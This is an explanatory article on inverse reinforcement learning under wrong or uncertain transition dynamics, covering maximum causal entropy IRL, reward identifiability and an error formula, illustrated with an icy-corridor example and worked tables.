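# Inverse reinforcement learning under wrong or uncertain transition dynamics

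## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The goal is expressed as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or move. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, while IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Economists have long had a similar idea, revealed preference, which treats a person's choices as evidence of their tastes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that work on preferences mostly deals with single choices, while IRL deals with long sequences of them.

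In a long sequence, an action matters mainly for what it makes possible later. To infer what someone wanted when they took an action that brings a reward ten steps later, an observer has to know or assume where the action was likely to lead. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too, even when the rest of the method is sound.

### States, policies and values

The agent's world is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition dynamics T(s'|s,a), the probability of arriving in state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

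An agent is on a path of three squares: Start, Middle and End. At each step, it can advance or wait. Advancing from Start or Middle always moves it to the next square, and waiting leaves it where it is. At End, both actions keep it there. Adding a reward and a discount makes this a complete MDP.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected total reward from state s onwards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Q(s,a) is the same expected total when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

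The occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

ρ(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

An agent that always advances from Start, with γ = 0.9, has occupancies of 0.10 at Start, 0.09 at Middle and 0.81 at End. End's occupancy is large because the agent stays there forever. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) use this normalised form in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. When the reward depends only on the state, a policy's value is the sum of ρ(s)r(s) over all states, divided by 1−γ. Two policies with the same occupancies therefore have the same value under every such reward, known or unknown.

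### The inverse problem and its two uses

Ng and Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). An agent called the expert follows a policy that comes from some reward function. An algorithm called the learner observes the policy and must recover the reward. In practice the learner observes only trajectories, but with enough of them it can estimate the policy by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state.

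People want to infer the reward for two different reasons, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007) called apprenticeship learning and preference elicitation. In apprenticeship learning, also called imitation, the aim is a machine that performs as well as the expert, and the reward is a means to that end. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but its policy performs close to the expert's when measured by that reward. This approach is useful for tasks such as driving, which many people can do but few could write a reward function for.

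In preference elicitation, the goal is to learn the reward itself. A biologist may want to know what an animal is pursuing, or a designer may want a system to learn what a person cares about. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, add a reason from economics. Rewards that only reproduce people's current behaviour may fail to predict what they do after circumstances change, so that forecast requires the rewards they actually face. A wrong reward that yields good imitation is therefore not enough for preference elicitation, though it is acceptable when imitation is the only goal.

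### Three models of the expert

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces a policy. Most algorithms use one of three such models, according to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The simplest assumption is that the expert is optimal and takes only actions with the highest possible Q-value. This assumption is brittle because a single mistake in the demonstrations may rule out every reward except a trivial one that makes all actions equally good.

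A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s,a)), where Q\* is the value of the action if all later choices are optimal and β sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. Every action has some chance of being chosen, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The model is odd in that the expert can make a mistake now but evaluates each action as if it would make none later.

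Maximum causal entropy (MCE) removes the oddity by building the randomness into the goal. The expert maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its own choices, entropy being a measure of how unpredictable they are. With the weight on the bonus set to 1, the solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

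The sum in the first line runs over next states, and the sum in the second runs over actions. In the classical version, V(s) is the largest Q. Here it is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q-values, which is a softened maximum. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 0, then V is 2.13 and the expert picks the better one 88 per cent of the time. If both are worth 2, V rises to 2.69, because two equally good options earn the full entropy bonus of log 2. A plan earns almost no bonus if all but one of the actions at each step lead to disaster, so this expert tends to prefer plans that leave room for error. In Skalse and Abate's example, a traveller takes a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with several changes, any of which could go wrong.

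Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices and leaves chance outcomes to T. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the randomness of the environment. Maximising this total would favour actions with uncertain outcomes merely because they are uncertain. The two entropies are the same in an environment without chance, so an earlier method, maximum entropy IRL, works there, but in other environments it can imply that experts are risk-seeking.

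All three models are crude compared with real human decision-making, and Skalse and Abate treat them as misspecified from the outset. Each model also uses a Q-function, and computing a Q-function requires a transition model, so any of these assumptions about the expert includes an assumption about the dynamics. The learner assumes dynamics T̂, which may differ from both the true dynamics T and what the expert believed.

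### One pass of MCE IRL

MCE IRL begins from a matching problem. Among all policies whose occupancies equal the expert's, find the one with the highest causal entropy. Any other choice would build in regularities that the data do not support. To solve it, Gleave and Toyer turn the matching requirement into a penalty, with one weight for each quantity to be matched. These weights enter the planning equations exactly where a reward would, which is what justifies reading them as one. With a separate reward for each state, the algorithm goes like this:

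1. Guess a reward, typically zero everywhere. This takes no transition model.
2. Plan. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the guessed reward and read off the policy. **This step uses T̂**, in the sum over next states.
3. Run that policy forward from the starting states and work out its occupancies. **This step uses T̂ again**, now to predict where the policy leads.
4. Compute the expert's occupancies directly from the demonstrations. This takes no model, though the true dynamics T helped to produce the counts.
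5. Compare the two. Raise the reward of states where the expert spends more time than the learner's policy does, and lower it where the expert spends less. The adjustment itself is plain subtraction. Then return to step 2, and stop when the gap is negligible.

Suppose that the expert on the three-square path advances nine times out of ten from both Start and Middle, and that γ is 0.9. At zero reward both actions look equally good to the planner, so the learner's first policy is a coin flip. It dawdles. The comparison comes out as follows, with a step size of 1 for the first adjustment:

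| State | Expert's occupancy | Learner's occupancy, first pass | First change in reward | Reward after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.110 | 0.182 | −0.072 | −0.78 |
| Middle | 0.098 | 0.149 | −0.051 | −0.54 |
| End | 0.792 | 0.669 | +0.123 | +1.32 |

The first adjustment already correctly gives End a higher reward than the other squares. Further adjustments widen the differences until the planned policy also advances nine times out of ten.

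In this example T̂ equals T, so the gap in step 5 can only come from the reward. If T̂ were wrong, the expert's occupancies would come from T and the learner's from T̂, but the algorithm could still adjust only the reward.

Gleave and Toyer's derivation makes the same assumption less visibly. MCE IRL can also be justified as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward that makes the expert's observed actions most probable. For a reward that is linear in its weights, they prove that this leads to the same updates as matching. The proof replaces the model's average over next states with the next states in the demonstrations, which they allow only if the expert acts in the same MDP (and, strictly, only with unlimited data). So when T̂ is wrong, the two justifications can lead to different rewards, and "the MCE reward" may depend on which one the programmer had in mind.

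### Why perfect data do not settle the reward

Even when the learner has the exact policy and the correct dynamics, discount and behavioural model, it cannot determine the reward.

The behaviour of an optimal expert does not determine its reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. The behaviour of an MCE expert reveals much more, because the probabilities of its actions show how much better one action is than another. But Cao and colleagues show by counting that it still does not determine the reward. With n states and k actions, a reward function r(s,a) has n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k−1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves one free number per state. On the three-square path, the reward has six unknowns and the policy supplies three numbers.

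Their theorem identifies the free numbers as the values of the states. Choose any function v(s) at all, and (with the entropy weight at 1) the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

reproduces the observed policy exactly, with v as its value function. The behaviour reveals how good an action is overall, and that total mixes reward now with prospects later. Nothing in the policy says how to divide it.

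Changing v in this formula amounts to a well-known operation, potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Pick a number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. On the three-square path, let the original reward be 1 for stepping from Middle to End and 0 for everything else. Give Middle a potential of 1 and the other squares 0:

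| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wait at Middle | 0 | −0.1 |
| Middle to End | 1 | 0 |
| Wait at Start, or stay at End | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the first column is rewarded for reaching End, while the agent in the second is rewarded for reaching Middle, penalised slightly for staying there, and given nothing for arriving at End. Both columns give a discounted total of 0.9 for walking straight through from Start, 0.81 for pausing once at Middle, and 0 for staying at Middle forever. An MCE expert would advance about 54 per cent of the time from each of the first two squares with either reward (the figure is low because a reward of 1 is modest compared with an entropy bonus of up to 0.69 per step), so an observer could not tell which reward the expert had, however long they watched.

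For any potential Φ, each +γΦ(s') along a trajectory cancels against the −Φ(s) of the following step after discounting, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's total shifts by this same amount, so the order of preference among policies does not change, and this holds under any dynamics.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that policies from the two noisy models, Boltzmann-rational and MCE, determine the reward up to potential shaping and, where the reward may also depend on the next state, one further kind of change that depends on the dynamics. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite tables to much more general state and action spaces, showing that for fixed dynamics the reward is identifiable up to shaping and changes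 in situations that never arise. An optimal policy leaves the reward considerably more ambiguous. This ambiguity can be harmful because some of the rewards consistent with the policy make different behaviour optimal in states the expert never visited.

Researchers handle the remaining ambiguity in several ways. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL keeps a probability distribution over all the compatible rewards, but Gleave and Toyer say the computation this requires has confined it to fairly simple environments. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one compatible reward, which gives a definite target to estimate. The rule is a convention and adds no information about what the expert wants.

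A stronger restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. On the three-square path, this removes all the ambiguity except a constant added everywhere, which is why the first table could list a single reward for each square. The restriction helps only if the expert's reward does depend on the state alone. Viano and colleagues adopt it because the actions that achieve a given goal change when the dynamics change, so a reward for taking a particular action in one environment may be wrong for another.

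## Which transition model is wrong, and in what way

MCE IRL uses T̂ both to plan and to predict where the plan leads. People plan according to their beliefs, so planning should use the dynamics the expert believes in, while prediction should use the dynamics of the environment where the expert acted. If the expert is mistaken about the dynamics, no single T̂ is right for both steps. A machine may then use the inferred reward in another environment, with a third set of dynamics.

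So there are four transition models to keep apart:

- The expert's world, T, determines where the expert's actions lead, and therefore which states appear in the demonstrations.
- The expert's belief about that world determines which actions the expert chooses.
- The learner's assumption, T̂, is the model with which the algorithm interprets those actions.
- The later world is where a machine acts on the inferred reward.

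The standard theory treats all four as the same model.

### An example of each mismatch

An expert's own model of the dynamics can be wrong. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers fitted a model of the dynamics the players believed in, and it described a slower game than the real one, in which the players' actions would have been closer to optimal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, observed the same misjudgment of gravity in ten players.

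IRL can fail even when the learner has the correct transition model, because the expert may believe a different one. In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues gave standard MCE IRL the real dynamics and demonstrations from a user who had false beliefs about them. The algorithm failed to learn the user's reward because it assumed that the user knew the real dynamics. It recovered accurate rewards once the researchers gave it an estimate of the user's beliefs.

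The learner's transition model can also differ from the dynamics of the expert's environment. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) studies an expert who acts in a real environment and a learner that works in a simulator with different dynamics. Viano and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that learns from demonstrations on another car with different technical characteristics. The learner's model is right for the car its policy will control but wrong for the expert's car.

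Finally, the dynamics under which the reward is used can differ from those in the demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the expert demonstrates under one family of dynamics, and the reward has to work under target dynamics that may lie outside it. Even if the learner has made no mistake about any dynamics, a small error in the reward that was harmless under the original dynamics can do harm under the new ones. Hong and colleagues point out that some adversarial environments have dynamics that amplify such errors, so they measure the error in the reward itself rather than the performance of a policy trained on it.

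In the table below, models with the same letter are identical:

| Situation | Expert's world | Expert's belief | Learner's assumption | Later world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | A | A | A | A |
| Player who misjudges gravity | A | B | A | A |
| Inaccurate simulator of a real robot | A | A | B | A |
| Two different cars | A | A | B | B |
| Reward reused in a new place | A | A | A | B |

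The simulator example and the two-car example have the same gap between T̂ and T but need different remedies. A more accurate simulator would solve the first problem. In the second, T̂ is already right for the car the learner will drive, but the learner lacks a separate model of the expert's car.

Demonstrations can expose only some of these gaps. Each record of a state, an action and the next state is evidence about the expert's world, so a learner with enough records can check T̂ against them. The records do not include what the expert expected to happen. Reddy and colleagues explain that the expert's choices reflect those expectations only indirectly, and they used training tasks with known rewards to infer them. A later section covers how to infer an expert's beliefs. The demonstrations may contain no evidence about the later world.

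### Chance is not error

An expert walks along an icy corridor beside a pit. When it commands "forward", it moves forward with probability 0.70 and slides one square left or right with probability 0.15 each, so the slip probability p is 0.30. If the learner's T̂ has the same probabilities, there is no model error, however often the expert slides. The soft Bellman equations average over next states, so they account for the slips. If the expert keeps well away from the pit, the learner can correctly read this as a precaution against sliding.

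By contrast, a learner's model of a deterministic environment can have the largest possible error. Suppose an agent's controls are reversed, so that "left" always moves it right and "right" always moves it left. A learner that does not know this will be wrong about the effect of both commands every time.

In the gridworlds of Hong and colleagues, the agent has a 30 per cent chance of travelling in a different direction from the one commanded. It can head for a goal with an unknown reward greater than 1, past lava that would trap it, or stop at a "waypoint" worth 1. The simulated demonstrator believes that unintended moves are rarer than they are, a bias that psychologists call the illusion of control. The error in its model is the difference between this belief and the true 30 per cent, not the randomness itself. The more confident the demonstrator is, the more it prefers the goal, even when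 the waypoint is much closer and safe to reach.

### Measuring the difference

Viano and colleagues define the distance between two transition models as

d_dyn(T, T') = max over (s,a) of Σ |T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a)|

where the sum runs over next states s'. For one state and action, the sum is the ℓ1 distance between the two next-state distributions. The maximum then picks the state and action where the models disagree most. The result is 0 for identical models and at most 2, which it reaches if, for some action, the models have no possible next state in common. The reversed controls give a distance of 2. Half of d_dyn is the largest difference in the probability that the two models assign to any event one step ahead, such as falling into the pit.

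If the learner's value of p in the corridor is 0.10, its T̂ gives probability 0.90 to moving forward and 0.05 to slipping to each side. The distance from the true model is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40. In general, the distance is twice the error in p if both models divide the slips between the two sides in the same proportions.

Because this measure is a maximum, a single badly modelled action can determine it, even in a state that nobody visits. It also doesn't account for what the next states are. If T̂ wrongly moves 0.05 of probability from the safe side of the corridor to the side with the pit, the distance is 0.10, and it would be the same if both sides were harmless.

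Viano and colleagues compare the dynamics of the environments in which the expert and the learner act. Hong and colleagues use the same formula to compare the expert's belief about the dynamics with the learner's assumption about them. A result about "the distance between the dynamics" therefore means little unless the reader knows which two models are being compared.

### Wrong parameters

The simplest error is a model that has the right form but the wrong value for a parameter, such as the slip probability. In a Lunar Lander experiment, Hong and colleagues varied a different parameter, the acceleration that the demonstrator expects from one unit of engine power.

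They also model the illusion of control by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling the results to sum to one. With n = 2, the corridor's 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 become about 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04, so an expert with this bias believes it slips about 8 per cent of the time. As n grows, the believed dynamics approach certainty. If the real slips were uneven, say 0.20 towards the pit and 0.10 away from it, squaring would also change their ratio from 2:1 to 4:1, so lowering p alone would not reproduce the bias.

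### Contamination

Contamination replaces the dynamics with a mixture, (1−ε)T + εT̄, where T is a nominal model and T̄ is another model. Viano and colleagues built their test environments this way. Their nominal model is a grid in which every move succeeds, and T̄ is uniform noise, which sends the agent to any square with equal probability, whatever action it takes. Unlike a slip in the corridor, this noise can move the agent to the far end of the grid.

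They give the expert's world a noise level ε_E and the learner's world a noise level ε_L. For any action, the two next-state distributions then differ by (ε_E − ε_L) times the difference between uniform noise and certain success. With |S| states, certain success puts probability 1 on the intended square and uniform noise puts 1/|S| there, a difference of 1 − 1/|S|. The other squares together make up the same amount again. This gives

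d_dyn = 2(1 − 1/|S|) |ε_L − ε_E|

With 100 states and noise levels of 0 and 0.2, the distance is 2 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.396. Only the difference between the noise levels matters, so levels of 0.1 and 0.3 would give the same distance.

Sometimes the contaminating model is unknown. Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward and allow the contaminating model to be any distribution. Contamination then describes a set of possible models, and robust methods, covered in a later section, plan for the worst of them.

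Every model in such a set lies within a distance of 2ε of the nominal one. Viano and colleagues also treat every model within that distance as belonging to the set. This is right when the nominal model is deterministic, but not for the corridor, because contamination with weight ε leaves every outcome with at least 1−ε of its nominal probability. With ε = 0.1, the chance of sliding to a given side can fall only from 0.15 to 0.135. A model with 0.80 for forward, 0.15 for one side and 0.05 for the other is therefore outside the set, even though it is within the permitted distance of 0.2.

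The difference matters when the learner has the wrong slip probability. If T̂ has p = 0.10 and the truth is 0.30, a contamination set around T̂ includes the truth once ε reaches 0.22, because the second part of the mixture can consist entirely of slips. If T̂ has p = 0.30 and the truth is 0.10, so that the learner overestimates the danger, ε has to reach 0.67, although d_dyn is 0.40 in both cases. Contamination is therefore a convenient way to allow for unexpected accidents, but it handles poorly the possibility that the world is safer than T̂ implies.

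### Sampling error and corrupted records

A learner that starts without a model can estimate T̂ by counting what follows each action. In 20 forward commands along the corridor, the expected number of slips is 6, but anything from 4 to 8 would be common, so the estimate of p could easily fall between 0.20 and 0.40. After 2,000 commands, the typical error is about 0.01. More data reduces this error, at rates given in a later section, but only for actions that somebody takes, so an expert who keeps away from the pit provides no information about the ice at its edge.

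The robust algorithm that Banerjee and Tsukamoto use updates from one observed transition at a time, treating the observed next state as the nominal model's only possible outcome. In the corridor, the resulting estimates average to the true probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, but every individual estimate is wrong. Its distance from the true distribution is 0.6 if the expert moved forward and 1.7 if it slipped.

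Corrupted records cause a different kind of error, one that more data does not remove. Suppose a faulty sensor replaces the square where the agent landed with a random one in 5 per cent of records. If these faults are independent of everything else, the learner's estimate of the transition model converges to 0.95T + 0.05T̄, where T̄ is uniform noise. This is the same contamination formula as before, but here the noise is only in the records. The expert did not have to plan for it, so a learner that assumes otherwise will misinterpret the expert's behaviour. Errors in the action column can do more damage, because the learner infers the expert's preferences from that column.

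### Commanded and executed moves

When the expert moves sideways, it may have slipped or chosen to. An expert on ice who always commands "forward" ends up ahead, to the left and to the right with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. An expert on a dry floor who deliberately steps to each side 15 per cent of the time produces the same distribution of movements. The probability of each next state is Σ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a), summed over actions, and a learner that sees only positions cannot tell how much of it comes from the policy π and how much from the dynamics T. To separate the two, the learner needs either the commands or the correct slip probability.

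Suppose that the expert in the corridor always commands "forward", but the log lists the move that it actually made. The learner then sees "forward" 70 per cent of the time and each sideways move 15 per cent of the time. An MCE expert's action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of their Q-values, so the learner calculates

Q(forward) − Q(left) = ln(0.70/0.15) ≈ 1.54

A correct log would contain no sideways commands, so the best-fitting difference would be infinite. The faulty log makes an overwhelming preference look moderate, and lengthening it only makes the learner more certain of 1.54.

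If the learner also estimates T̂ from this log, it will wrongly infer that the ice has no effect, because every recorded "left" ends on the left. It cannot detect this error from the log, which is consistent with a corridor without slips where the expert often steps towards the pit on purpose. The learner will therefore conclude that the expert does not mind the pit very much.

A learner that has the correct dynamics from another source can detect the problem. It would treat the recorded moves as commands and apply the slips to them a second time. If sideways commands slip in the same way as forward ones, it would predict that the expert moves forward 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in the records.

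A person's commands can also differ from their intentions. Reddy and colleagues asked their Lunar Lander players to rate statements from 1 to 7, where 7 meant strong agreement. Players without assistance gave "My actions were carried out" an average of 4.83, but "My intended actions were carried out" only 2.75. False beliefs about the dynamics can lead a person to choose a command that doesn't achieve what they intend, whereas slips happen when a command is executed. Even a perfect log of commands would therefore not remove the effect of false beliefs.

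### Errors about something other than the dynamics

Other errors in the behavioural model can also distort the inferred reward, and some are hard to distinguish from an error in the dynamics.

The mildest case is when the learner is wrong about how random the expert's choices are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this error only rescales the reward. If the expert favours better actions twice as strongly as the learner assumes, the learner infers a reward twice as large. Skalse and Abate (2024) confirm in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, for the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, an error of any size in this randomness leaves the preference order over policies unchanged. They find that this does not hold for a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

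Discount errors can look exactly like dynamics errors. In the gridworlds of Hong and colleagues, a short-sighted demonstrator prefers the nearby waypoint to the distant goal, and so might one who overestimates the chance of slipping into lava. The two explanations are mathematically identical if, for example, an expert has a discount factor of 0.9 and believes that every step carries a 10 per cent chance that the ice gives way and ends the task, with nothing more to gain or lose. Each step of delay then multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the expert behaves like one who trusts the ice and has a discount factor of 0.81. Their choices in the corridor would be the same unless someone convinced both that the ice was safe, in which case the first expert would change its behaviour.

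Limits on a person's planning cause a similar problem. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one takes too much computation. Slow reactions could also explain their Lunar Lander result, since a player who cannot keep up might also do better in a slower game. The slower game's fit to the players' actions therefore doesn't prove that they believed the game was slower.

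The learner may also be wrong about which options the expert considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two wrongly infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices, even though its transition model is correct.

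In one of their gridworld experiments the transitions were deterministic and known, so any error in the inferred reward had to come from the robot's assumption about which routes the simulated person had considered. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person took a long route through lava, and the robot inferred a badly wrong reward.

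Freedman and colleagues note that such an error is easy to detect if the person picks something the robot had assumed was impossible. The same is true of errors in the dynamics. If a learner assumes that a corridor has no ice, the first recorded slip shows that the assumption is wrong. If it assumes a slip probability of 0.10 and the true probability is higher, no single slip contradicts the assumption, and the learner can detect the error only by checking whether slips are too frequent.

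## How a wrong transition model changes the inferred reward

Suppose an MCE expert knows the true dynamics T, and the learner has the expert's exact policy, the correct discount factor and the correct behavioural model, but the wrong dynamics. Then there is an exact formula for the error in the inferred reward.

### The error formula

The derivation starts from the inversion that Cao and colleagues proved. With the free function v set to the expert's own values V, it returns the expert's reward:

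r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

The learner does the same calculation with T̂ in place of T:

r̂(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T̂(s'|s,a) V(s')

The first two terms are the same in both lines, so subtracting one line from the other leaves

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T̂(s'|s,a)] V(s')

The learner has no access to V and may use another function, V + w. This adds w(s) − γ Σ T̂(s'|s,a) w(s') to the inferred reward. The added term is potential shaping with Φ = −w, averaged over the next states under T̂. The formula therefore gives the inferred reward up to potential shaping under T̂.

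The error in an action's inferred reward is the discounted expected value of the next state under the true dynamics, minus the same quantity under the learner's model. If the action leads to better states than the model predicts, the learner attributes the difference to the action itself and infers too high a reward for it, or too low a reward if the states are worse.

A wrong transition model causes more error in the inferred reward when it shifts probability between states of very different value. In the earlier case, T̂ wrongly shifts 0.05 of probability to the side with the pit. If the pit is worth 6 less than the safe side, the inferred reward for that move is too high by 0.3, before discounting. If both sides are equally good, the error is zero, although d_dyn is the same.

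Longer horizons make the error larger, because V sums discounted future rewards. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step while it stays upright, and the learner underestimates the chance of a fatal fall by 0.1. At γ = 0.9, staying upright is worth about 1, and the error is 0.09, slightly less than one step's reward. At γ = 0.99, staying upright is worth about 10, and the error is 0.99, roughly ten steps' reward.

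Proofs about optimal experts contain the same term. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the true and estimated rewards using the same value function and subtracts one from the other. The difference is (T − T̂)V plus a term for errors in the estimated expert policy. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the result to several agents, but takes the absolute value of each next state's contribution before adding them up. The resulting bound still holds but can be very loose. If two next states are both worth 10 and the estimated model shifts 0.1 of probability from one to the other, the bound is 2 before discounting, while (T − T̂)V is zero.

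### The corridor as a single choice

The icy corridor illustrates this error. We can simplify the walk to a single decision without discounting, in which the expert takes either the short way along the edge of the pit or a safe detour worth 0.5. The short way reaches a goal worth 1 with probability 1 − p and ends in the pit, worth −c, with probability p, where p is now the chance of slipping into the pit at any point on the walk.

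Let p = 0.2 and c = 5. The short way is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, which is 0.7 less than the detour. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 takes the short way 33 per cent of the time. An MCE expert does the same, because the two models agree when there is only one decision.

The learner sees the 33 per cent and works out that the short way must be worth −0.2. It already knows that the goal is worth 1 and the detour 0.5, and it wants the penalty for the pit. With an assumed slip probability p̂, it solves (1 − p̂) − p̂ĉ = −0.2, which gives

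ĉ = 1.2/p̂ − 1

ĉ is 5 if p̂ is correct, 11 if p̂ is 0.1, and 2 if p̂ is 0.4. The less likely the learner assumes slips are, the larger the penalty it must infer for the pit to explain why the expert avoids the edge so often.

Rearranging the equation gives p̂(1 + ĉ) = p(1 + c) = 1.2. The expert's behaviour determines only the product of the slip probability and the drop in value from the goal to the pit, so halving p̂ doubles the inferred drop.

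The error formula gives an answer that looks different. For p̂ = 0.1, the goal is 0.1 less likely under the true model than under T̂, and the pit is 0.1 more likely, so the error is −0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.6. The pit keeps its correct penalty of 5, and the learner infers an additional penalty of 0.6 for taking the short way. The two answers differ by potential shaping under T̂. Lowering the pit's value by 6 makes the short way worse by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 in the learner's model, which has the same effect as the additional penalty.

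In general, moving an error from the action to the pit multiplies it by 1/p̂, so underestimating the slip probability distorts the inferred penalty more than overestimating it by the same amount. An error of magnitude 0.6 on the action becomes an error of magnitude 6 on the pit when p̂ = 0.1, but only 2 when p̂ = 0.3.

When p̂ = 0, the learner cannot compensate for its wrong transition model by changing the pit's reward. It assumes the floor is dry, so it values the short way at 1 however bad the pit is, and predicts that the expert goes short 62 per cent of the time. No pit penalty lowers this prediction to the expert's rate of 33 per cent. If the learner can also assign a reward to the corridor, it infers a reward of −1.2 for walking there. This accounts for the expert's avoidance of the corridor, but the learner cannot attribute that avoidance to the pit.

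The same formula covers an expert with false beliefs. The first line of the derivation describes how the expert plans, so if the expert is mistaken, T is the transition model it believes and V is the value it expects. Suppose that the penalty is 5 and the expert believes that p is 0.1 when it is really 0.2. The expert then values the short way at 0.4 and takes it 48 per cent of the time. A learner that knows the true slip probability infers a penalty of only 2, because it attributes the effect of the expert's overconfidence to a lower penalty.

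Hong and colleagues found in simulations that the error in the inferred reward depends on more than how wrong the demonstrator's belief about slips is. They used three gridworlds that differed in the position of the waypoint. As the demonstrator's belief moved away from the truth, the reward error grew much faster in one grid than in the others. The demonstrator's behaviour also changed fastest in that grid, and the change in behaviour predicted the reward error better than the error in the dynamics did.

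### Why the error stays hidden

A natural way to check an inferred reward is to plan with it and see whether the resulting policy resembles the expert. This check fails to detect the error when the planner uses the same T̂. Put r̂ into the soft Bellman equations with T̂, and the two uses of T̂ cancel:

r̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s'|s,a) V(s') = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') = Q(s,a)

The learner's Q-values and action probabilities all match the expert's, however wrong T̂ is, as long as the learner can choose any reward r(s,a). In the corridor, a learner with p̂ = 0.1 and ĉ = 11 values the short way at 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, and one with p̂ = 0.4 and ĉ = 2 values it at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Both take the short way 33 per cent of the time. Testing them on more of the same expert's choices in the same corridor would not tell them apart, because both would predict those choices correctly.

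The error does no harm when the learner only has to imitate the expert in the same real corridor. The learner's policy is identical to the expert's, so it performs equally well there, even though the learner's explanation of that policy is wrong.

Because the errors in the reward and the transition model cancel, correcting only the transition model can also make the imitation worse. Suppose an engineer measures the ice and corrects p̂ from 0.1 to 0.2 but leaves ĉ at 11. The estimated value of the short way falls to −1.4, and the machine takes it only 13 per cent of the time. The engineer has to infer the reward again whenever the transition model changes.

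Outcomes can reveal a wrong transition model that the expert's choices don't expose. Over 1,000 walks, the expert takes the short route about 332 times and falls about 66 times, while a learner with p̂ = 0.1 expects about 33 falls. But if T̂ is right and the expert's beliefs are wrong, the falls will match the learner's prediction and won't reveal the error.

### Using the reward in a different place

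The two errors no longer cancel when the reward is used with a different slip probability. The table shows the value of the short way under the true penalty and the two wrong penalties. The short way is the better choice when its value is above 0.5.

| Slip probability in the new place | True penalty, 5 | Inferred penalty, 11 | Inferred penalty, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
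| 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | −1.40 | 0.40 |

At a slip probability of 0.05, the short way is better, but a machine with ĉ = 11 takes the detour and loses 0.2 per trip. At 0.10, the detour is better, but a machine with ĉ = 2 takes the short way and loses 0.1 per trip on average.

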